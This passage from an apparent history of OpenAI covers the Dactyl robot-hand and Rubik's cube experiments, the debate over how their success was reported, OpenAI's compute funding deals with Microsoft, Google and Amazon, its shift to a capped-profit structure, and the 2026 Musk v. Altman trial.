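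Andrychowicz and colleagues ran ten trials of each policy on the robot and counted successive rotations. A trial ended when the hand dropped the object, spent 80 seconds on one target or reached 50 rotations.

| Policy | Median rotations | Best trial |
|---|---|---|
| All randomizations, motion tracking | 13 | 50 |
| All randomizations, vision | 11.5 | 46 |
| No sensor noise, motion tracking | 8.5 | 45 |
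| No random physics, motion tracking | 2 | 7 |
| No added delays, backlash or similar effects, motion tracking | 2 | 16 |
| No randomizations, motion tracking | 0 | 6 |
| All randomizations but no memory, motion tracking | 3 | 15 |

The difference between 13 and 0 is strong evidence that randomization worked, but 13 and 11.5 are too close to mean much, given that the ten trials of the best-known policy ranged from 1 rotation to 50. The same policy had a median of 50 in simulation, the maximum, so it lost much of its ability on the real hand. The roboticist Leslie Kaelbling was still "kind of amazed" by the result, according to MIT Technology Review's *A robot hand taught itself to solve a Rubik's Cube*.

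With further training, Dactyl also managed a median of 5 rotations with an octagonal prism. With a sphere, it managed only a few rotations in a row. The team had not randomized anything to do with rolling, and small flaws in the hand, such as screw holes, may also matter more for an object that rolls.

The hand broke often, most commonly at the wrist joint that carried the most weight. With that joint locked, the median number of consecutive successful rotations rose to 28.5. Repairs changed how the hand behaved, and the team had to collect results at different times. At one point, one engineer kept getting better results than everyone else with the same policy because his faster laptop hid a timing bug.

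When OpenAI retested the 2018 policy on the newer version of the hand in 2019, its median number of consecutive successful rotations fell from 13 to 2. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) lists changes to both the robot and the simulation as the likely cause.

Adding hardware sped up training more than it had in Dota. With 8 GPUs and 6,144 cores instead of 1 GPU and 768 cores, the policy reached 20 successive rotations in simulation about 5.5 times faster. Reaching the same skill with eight times the hardware therefore used about 45% more computing in total, while a similar increase in Dota used about 220% more. One likely reason is that the robot test started with a much smaller batch, 25,600 steps per update compared with 122,880 in Dota. Doubling Dactyl's hardware again made training to 40 rotations about 1.8 times faster, but further increases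 helped less.

### The "full cycle"

OpenAI wrote that Dactyl "completes a full cycle of AI development", in which the company had developed a new learning algorithm, scaled it massively on hard simulated tasks and applied the resulting system to the real world. It called repeating this cycle at increasing scale its "primary route" towards safe AGI.

Each of these steps did happen, but Dactyl is weak evidence that repeating them would lead to AGI. OpenAI reused the training software from Dota on a real robot but no learned skills, so Dactyl did not demonstrate the transfer of knowledge that Sutskever had called missing in 2017. Engineers had to build and calibrate a new simulator for the hand, decide what to randomize and write a new reward. The policy also didn't need massive scale, since it trained in about two days with a single optimizer machine.

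Dactyl is much better evidence that PPO was a general method. The same code worked for a five-player contest and for a hand with no opponent, and Andrychowicz and colleagues found that it needed little tuning. They noted that their results contradicted a common belief that the deep reinforcement learning of the time could not solve complex problems on real robots. But the route to AGI still depended on rich enough simulators, and Rapid did not make those easier to build.

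### The Rubik's cube

OpenAI then repeated the process with a harder object, a Rubik's cube. Its robotics team had been working towards solving one with a robot hand since May 2017, and a simulated hand succeeded that July. The physical hand did not solve one until October 2019, according to OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019).

This time the team used Rapid to train both the control policy and the vision network. Training the control policy took several months on 64 GPUs and 29,440 processor cores, and used about 13,000 years of experience. This was 130 times as much as the block task had required, and more than a quarter of what OpenAI Five had used.

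Irpan (2019) noted that the new network also handled its inputs much as OpenAI Five did, turning each type of observation into 512 numbers and adding the results together. Engineers could then add an observation without changing the shape of the rest of the network. For larger changes, they trained a new network to imitate the old one, which avoided starting from scratch, much as surgery had in Dota.

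The main new technique was automatic domain randomization. In 2018 people had chosen the range for each randomized property by hand. With the new technique, training began with a single simulated environment based on measurements of the robot. The program picked one property, such as the size of the cube, set it to the edge of its current range and tested the policy there. It widened the range slightly if the average score was high enough and narrowed it if the score was too low. By the end, gravity varied between 6 and 14 metres per second squared, against 9.8 on Earth.

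Akkaya and colleagues compared the two approaches on the old block task, with the same settings and about 14 days of training each. On the robot, the policy trained with automatic ranges achieved a median of 11.5 rotations, compared with 1 for the policy trained with the hand-picked ranges of 2018. This is good evidence for the new technique, though again from only ten trials per policy.

They measured the breadth of the randomization as

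H = (1/d) × Σ log(high_i − low_i)

where d is the number of randomized properties and high_i and low_i are the ends of each range. For the Rubik's cube, a policy with two weeks of training reached H = −0.084 and averaged 3.8 successful moves on the robot. The best policy reached H = 0.479 and averaged 26.8. The difference of 0.563 means that its ranges were typically e^0.563, or about 1.8, times as wide. But it had also trained for months on more machines, so this comparison can't separate the benefit of variety from the benefit of more training.

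The best policy also adapted during a trial. In simulation, its first flip of the cube took about 5.6 seconds, and later flips took about 4. When the researchers wiped its memory partway through, it slowed again and then recovered. On the real hand, it could still make several moves with some fingers tied together, or while someone poked the cube with a toy giraffe.

### Success rates and the argument about "solving"

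OpenAI announced that the hand solved the cube 60% of the time, and 20% of the time from a maximally difficult scramble. Both figures come from the same ten trials. In each, the hand started with a solved cube and tried to carry out one fixed scramble, which Akkaya and colleagues treated as equivalent to solving it. The full scramble took 43 moves, counting face turns and flips of the whole cube. The hand completed it twice and got at least halfway six times. If every move were equally likely to fail, a 20% success rate would mean the hand managed each move about 96% of the time.

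The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called OpenAI's announcement misleading. *Rubik's Cube Solving Robot Hand Sparks Debate in the AI Community* (Wiltz, 2019) reports that his main objection was that the robot had not worked out how to solve the puzzle. A conventional program, Kociemba's algorithm, chose the moves, and the neural networks carried them out. OpenAI's post disclosed this, but Irpan pointed out that the accompanying video did not mention it. He also thought the use of a conventional solver hardly mattered for robotics, because knowing the next move doesn't make it easier for a hand to perform.

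The sensors were a more serious problem. In the trials behind the 60% and 20% figures, the cube contained electronics that reported the angle of each face over Bluetooth. Irpan could not find this stated in the post. When the system had to measure these angles with cameras, it got halfway in two trials out of ten and never completed the scramble.

Marcus made the same point on Twitter, saying that the success rate for a fully scrambled cube without sensors was zero. Wojciech Zaremba, who led the robotics team, had already said that results without sensors were weaker. He replied to Marcus, "Not true Gary," but gave no other figure. Marcus was right about the published trials, in which all ten attempts failed. Zaremba may have been thinking of other attempts. Ten failures also don't prove that the system could never succeed, since a system that works a quarter of the time has about a 6% chance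 of failing ten times in a row.

Sutskever complained of "bad faith criticism", according to The Next Web's *Why a robot that can solve Rubik's Cube one-handed*. Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University called the research interesting but the press releases "weapons-grade".

Irpan, who had tried domain randomization himself, questioned whether scale explained the results. A more accurate model of the hand's tendons had raised performance from 4.8 face rotations to 14.3. He concluded that randomization replaces some engineering time with GPU time but still requires a good simulator, and that much of the progress since 2018 came from learning how to simulate a Rubik's cube. The block comparison shows that automatic randomization also helped, but he was right that OpenAI had not achieved its results by adding computing power alone.

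### Why OpenAI closed the robotics team

OpenAI stopped its robotics research in October 2020. It made no announcement, and Zaremba revealed the decision in 2021 on the Gradient Dissent podcast episode *What could make AI conscious?* He said that AI was advancing quickly wherever data was plentiful, and that robotics didn't have enough. His team had thought it could "go very far with self-generated data and reinforcement learning", but he now believed that pre-training on existing data, such as the next-word prediction behind GPT-3, gave a model "100X cheaper IQ points".

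In VentureBeat's *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team*, an OpenAI spokesperson said that reinforcement learning with human feedback was also producing faster progress. So OpenAI was keeping reinforcement learning but abandoning its 2018 plan to have agents learn from scratch in ever larger simulations. VentureBeat suggested that the cost of robotics may also have been a factor. Zaremba's explanation is credible because it counted against his own project. He said he would probably have continued if OpenAI had been a robotics company.

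OpenAI began rebuilding a robotics team in 2024, according to a Forbes report excerpted by OODA Loop. TMTPost's *OpenAI Builds Humanoid Robotics Lab, Expands More Than Fourfold Since Launch* (2026) reports that by January 2026 OpenAI had about 100 people collecting data in a robotics lab, where workers were training a robotic arm to do household tasks.

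## Paying for the compute: Musk, Google and Microsoft, 2016 to 2019

Rapid let OpenAI use thousands of machines for one experiment, but OpenAI was a non-profit that relied on donations to pay for them. Between 2016 and 2019, OpenAI moved its computing from Amazon to Microsoft, then to Google, then back to Microsoft. Over the same period, it lost its largest donor and set up a company that could take investors' money.

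Most of the evidence comes from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. His lawyers picked many of the exhibits to support his case, and OpenAI published others to support its own.

### The Azure discount

When OpenAI started, Altman and Brockman planned to raise $100 million. Musk thought this sounded hopeless, suggested announcing $1 billion and offered to cover whatever others did not give. According to OpenAI (2024), the non-profit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

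Discounts on computing were therefore worth about as much as donations. In 2016 OpenAI used Amazon's cloud, where it got $50 million of computing for $10 million. That August, with the Amazon contract about to run out, Altman told Musk that he had negotiated a $50 million "compute donation" from Microsoft over three years. GeekWire reviewed more than 200 court documents and found that Microsoft wanted to win a well-known customer from Amazon and draw attention to the new GPU service on Azure, its cloud platform.

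In its emails, Microsoft described the deal as $60 million of services for $10 million, which matches Altman's figure if by "donation" he meant the difference. Microsoft expected to lose $15 million over the three years. But OpenAI was on course to use up the services in half that time, according to the emails quoted in PC Gamer's *Microsoft might be all-in on OpenAI now*.

### The $300 million request

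In June 2017 Musk spoke to Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and asked for 10,000 servers with the latest Nvidia GPUs for the Dota project. He told his colleagues there was "a good chance they will do it". The request was large even by OpenAI's standards, since Sutskever asked for 5,000 GPUs a month later.

Nadella congratulated Altman after the one-against-one bot beat Dendi on 11 August. Altman then proposed a partnership on the five-against-five game. He wrote that it would need about $300 million of computing at list prices, and that OpenAI could pay for some of it "but not that much". OpenAI did not expect to pay the list price, which was more than twice what the non-profit has ever raised in donations. At the 2016 discount, the same services would have cost $50 million.

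Jason Zander, who ran Azure, was open to the idea. He thought publicity from Altman and Musk would help Azure, and he was willing to count a reasonable loss as marketing. But according to Windows Central's *Microsoft feared that OpenAI might jump to Amazon and badmouth Azure*, he wrote that the deal would have to bring in more than $500 million of extra revenue to make sense. His team put the cost at about $150 million more than the existing contract, or ten times the loss Microsoft had expected in 2016, and Zander called this "a non-starter".

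Microsoft's marketing staff had a separate objection, because they understood earlier guidance from Nadella to mean the company did not want to promote "machines beating humans". Zander thought they were taking the guidance too literally and would have gone ahead if the deal had made financial sense, so the price seems to have mattered more than their objection.

Altman then made a smaller proposal. OpenAI would share its technology with Xbox, Microsoft's games business, and help it use reinforcement learning, in return for more sponsorship of the Dota research. The Xbox team was interested but would not pay for the $35–50 million in Azure credits OpenAI wanted.

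The argument inside Microsoft continued into January 2018. Nadella wrote that Musk was telling everyone OpenAI was on the verge of big AGI breakthroughs. Nadella could see that OpenAI was pushing AI harder than Microsoft's own teams or customers, but Microsoft was only renting out cheap hardware and learning nothing from it. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, was "highly skeptical" of a breakthrough and complained that OpenAI treated Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs". Harry Shum, who led AI research, had visited OpenAI a year earlier and seen no sign of a breakthrough.

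Eric Horvitz, another senior researcher, suspected that the point of the Dota work was to show how AI can "crush humans", because Musk wanted people to fear AI. The evidence from OpenAI suggests that it chose Dota because the game was popular and practical to work with, and Sutskever treated it in his emails as a test of scale.

What worried the executives about refusing was Amazon. Scott imagined OpenAI going there "in a huff" and disparaging Azure on the way out. A colleague feared that it would then produce a major innovation and share it with Microsoft's competitor. (PC Gamer attributes this email to Zander, while Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn't impressed by OpenAI's early work* attributes it to Horvitz.)

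Scott later testified that by March 2018 OpenAI had recently left Azure for Google, according to GeekWire's report from the trial. So OpenAI Five trained on computers belonging to Google, which also owned DeepMind, the lab that Musk most wanted OpenAI to compete with.

### Did Nadella agree?

In a court filing quoted by PC Gamer, Musk's lawyers say that Musk called Nadella in 2017 to ask for more discounted computing for Dota, and that "Nadella agreed". GeekWire, however, treats Altman's August email as a follow-up to Musk's call and reports that Microsoft declined.

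The two accounts are compatible if Musk and Altman made separate requests. Nadella may have agreed to something in June, such as letting OpenAI use its existing credits faster, before his executives rejected the much larger request in August. Musk did thank Microsoft for its help on the night of the Dendi match. But he wrote only of a good chance in his email after the June call, so the lawyers claim more than the best evidence from the time supports.

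Either way, PC Gamer was probably wrong to conclude that this arrangement supplied the computing behind OpenAI Five in June 2018, because OpenAI had already moved to Google by then.

### The for-profit talks and Musk's exit

On 13 July 2017 Brockman met Musk to discuss merging OpenAI with Cerebras, a start-up that designed AI chips. The conversation turned to OpenAI's legal structure. According to Brockman's account that evening, Musk said that a non-profit had been right at first but might not be right any longer, and Brockman and Sutskever agreed. A week later Brockman proposed a for-profit company for AI research and hardware, starting in 2018.

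On the night the bot beat Dendi, Musk wrote to the other founders: "Time to make the next step for OpenAI. This is the triggering event." Six weeks of negotiation over the for-profit followed. The Dota win seems to have determined when the talks began, but the idea of a for-profit was at least a month older.

The talks failed over control. Musk wanted between 50% and 60% of the shares, the job of chief executive and initial control of the board. He said that his control of the board would soon be diluted as other members joined. On 15 September his wealth manager registered a company, Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc., for the purpose. Five days later Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that the structure could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They were also unsure of Altman, and asked why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him.

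Musk replied within ten minutes that discussions were over. He said he would stop funding OpenAI until the others committed to staying, because otherwise he was "a fool" giving them free money to create a start-up. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, covered salaries and running costs in the meantime.

Musk then proposed merging OpenAI into Tesla, with an initial budget of $1 billion. The team did not want to work at Tesla. In January 2018, according to OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Musk briefly supported raising $10 billion by selling a new cryptocurrency, then changed his mind. On 31 January he wrote that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". He left the board in February, saying he would pursue AGI at Tesla.

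### The capped-profit company

By March 2018 OpenAI was telling Microsoft about plans for a commercial arm. Scott wondered in an email whether the big donors knew, since he couldn't imagine that they had funded an open research effort so that it could become a closed, for-profit one. He testified in 2026 that he had been thinking of Hoffman, a friend who sat on Microsoft's board. Later in 2018, Altman told Scott over dinner that Hoffman was investing in the new company and that OpenAI was raising $500 million.

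On 17 December 2018 Altman wrote to Musk that he was working on a deal to move OpenAI's computing from Google to Microsoft. He added that OpenAI had enough money for about two years, even with aggressive growth. Musk answered on 26 December that several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it."

OpenAI announced its new structure on 11 March 2019. Most of the staff moved to a company called OpenAI LP, which could sell stakes to investors and give stakes to employees, with a limit on what each could earn. The first investors could get back at most 100 times what they put in, and any return beyond that would go to the non-profit. The non-profit's board controlled the company, and only a minority of board members could hold a financial stake in it.

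OpenAI (2019) said it had decided to scale "much faster than we'd planned" and would need to invest billions of dollars in cloud computing, staff and supercomputers. The announcement came a month before OpenAI Five beat the world champions, so that win did not influence the decision.

On 22 July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, with an option to invest another $1 billion. Microsoft also became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and preferred partner for selling its technology. OpenAI (2019) wrote that its work required "a lot of capital for computational power", and that building a product to cover the cost would have meant changing its focus. It chose to license technology to Microsoft instead.

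Microsoft had no seat on the board, but major decisions, such as a merger or a change of structure, needed the approval of investors who had contributed most of the capital. Microsoft had supplied 85%, so it had an effective veto. That share implies that everyone else had put in only about $176 million, well short of the $500 million that Altman had mentioned to Scott.

The cap was not very restrictive. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, observed that it was larger than the value of 90% of public companies. She expected Microsoft to profit mainly from OpenAI's use of Azure.

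### How much Dota had to do with it

OpenAI says its progress on Dota in 2017 showed that it "would need far more compute than we initially imagined", which led it to seek billions of dollars. OpenAI wrote this while defending itself against Musk, but emails from the time partly support the claim. In June 2017 Sutskever used Dota as his example of why experiments had to grow, and two months later Altman asked for $300 million of computing for the next stage of the Dota project.

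Dota alone did not require billions, however. In November 2017 Brockman drafted a statement to Musk in his private notes, estimating that OpenAI would need no more than $150 million for all of 2018. He wrote that more money would not make the team move faster at that point. OpenAI then trained OpenAI Five for more than eight months while it was still purely a non-profit, and Altman thought it had enough money left for two years. The figures in the billions came from estimates of what AGI would cost, such as Sutskever's upper figure of $10 billion for hardware, which rested only partly on Dota, though Dota made it easier to believe that spending on that scale would pay off.

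If OpenAI did need billions, it had good reason to doubt that donors would provide them. In January 2018 Brockman reported some appetite for donations and a "very large appetite for investments". Musk, who said he had supplied 70% of the cash, warned that donors would "run to the hills" when they saw the $10 billion figure. But OpenAI had spent only a few months looking for donations on that scale, so although a non-profit route looked unpromising, the documents don't show that it was impossible. In October 2019 Altman said that OpenAI would probably need more capital than any non-profit had ever raised (Vanian, 2019). He was right that it would need much more, and OpenAI has since committed to spend $250 billion on Azure.

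Robotics added little to this need, because Dactyl used far less computing than OpenAI Five. The evidence linking robotics to fundraising is about publicity. Brockman's draft statement includes the hypothesis that "after robot hand and 5v5" OpenAI would be in a "totally diff world" for raising money. OpenAI's announcement of the capped-profit company listed robotics among its breakthroughs, and the Microsoft announcement mentioned robotic control as one of the field's advances since 2012. Nothing in the Microsoft emails or testimony suggests that the hand persuaded anyone there to invest, and the hand did not solve a Rubik's cube until three months after the deal.

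### Why Microsoft changed its mind

Microsoft declined to sponsor the Dota work for $50 million in early 2018, but eighteen months later it invested $1 billion in OpenAI for reasons other than Dota. In June 2019 Scott told Nadella and Microsoft's co-founder Bill Gates that he had been "highly dismissive" while OpenAI and DeepMind competed over the "most impressive game-playing stunt". According to Windows Central, he began to take their work seriously when they turned to language.

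Scott wrote in his email that he became "very, very worried" when he examined how far Microsoft had fallen behind Google in training models. Nadella forwarded the email to Hood as a good explanation of why he wanted the deal. In a memo to the board that month, Scott and Hood argued that Microsoft lacked the people and experience to catch up safely alone. It also needed what Scott called a "frontier AI workload", a customer whose demands would show Microsoft what infrastructure to build. Microsoft (2019) likewise presented the partnership as a way to extend Azure's abilities in large-scale AI.

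Nadella's emphasis was slightly different in his deposition, where he testified that he and Scott chose OpenAI because its work on large language models looked more promising than other approaches. Gates had wanted Microsoft to build its own AI. Nadella was speaking after ChatGPT had made language models look like the obvious choice, so Scott's email is better evidence of what drove the decision in 2019. The two reasons are still compatible, since Google's lead explains why Microsoft wanted a partner and OpenAI's work on language models helps explain why Microsoft chose it.

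Dota contributed indirectly by helping to convince OpenAI's leaders that they needed far more computing, and they built a company that could accept Microsoft's money. It had also been the kind of demanding workload that Scott wanted in 2019, but in 2017 Microsoft saw it mainly as an expense. According to GeekWire, Nadella later stressed the investment's risk, testifying that no one else had been willing to fund the lab. In fact, Hoffman and Khosla Ventures had already invested, though nobody else had offered close to a billion dollars.

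### Musk v. Altman

Musk sued in 2024, and the case went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026. He argued that Altman and Brockman "stole a charity" by using his donations of $38 million to build a business that made them rich, with Microsoft's help. His lawyer Steven Molo said Altman and Brockman had moved the non-profit's staff and intellectual property into the company, leaving the non-profit a shell. OpenAI replied that Musk had attached no conditions to his gifts, had wanted a for-profit himself, and was trying to hurt a competitor of his own AI company. Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026) sets out the closing arguments.

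OpenAI wanted investors because computing was expensive, but that does not settle whether the founders were entitled to turn to them. Musk's best evidence is Brockman's notes from November 2017. Brockman wrote that converting the non-profit without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt", and that Musk could correctly say they had not been honest about still wanting a for-profit. OpenAI answers that Brockman was deciding whether to accept Musk's demand for a commitment to the non-profit, and that Brockman and Sutskever never gave one.

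Musk's conduct weakens his case more. He had registered a for-profit version of OpenAI and tried to merge the lab into Tesla. When OpenAI sent him the capped-profit announcement in advance, he asked only that it make clear he had no financial interest in the company. Still, wanting a for-profit that he controlled did not mean he agreed to fund one for other people, and he had objected to doing so in a September 2017 email.

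The court did not resolve this. On 18 May 2026, a nine-member advisory jury unanimously found in less than two hours that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed, as Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports. The jury evidently thought he had known about the conduct he complained of more than three years before he sued. Jurors did not have to decide whether Microsoft had aided a breach of trust, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, and the judge dismissed that claim too.

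Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit and insisted that the founders had enriched themselves and the only question was when, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the judge suggested an appeal would be difficult because the date by which he should have sued was a question of fact and the jury had substantial evidence for its answer.
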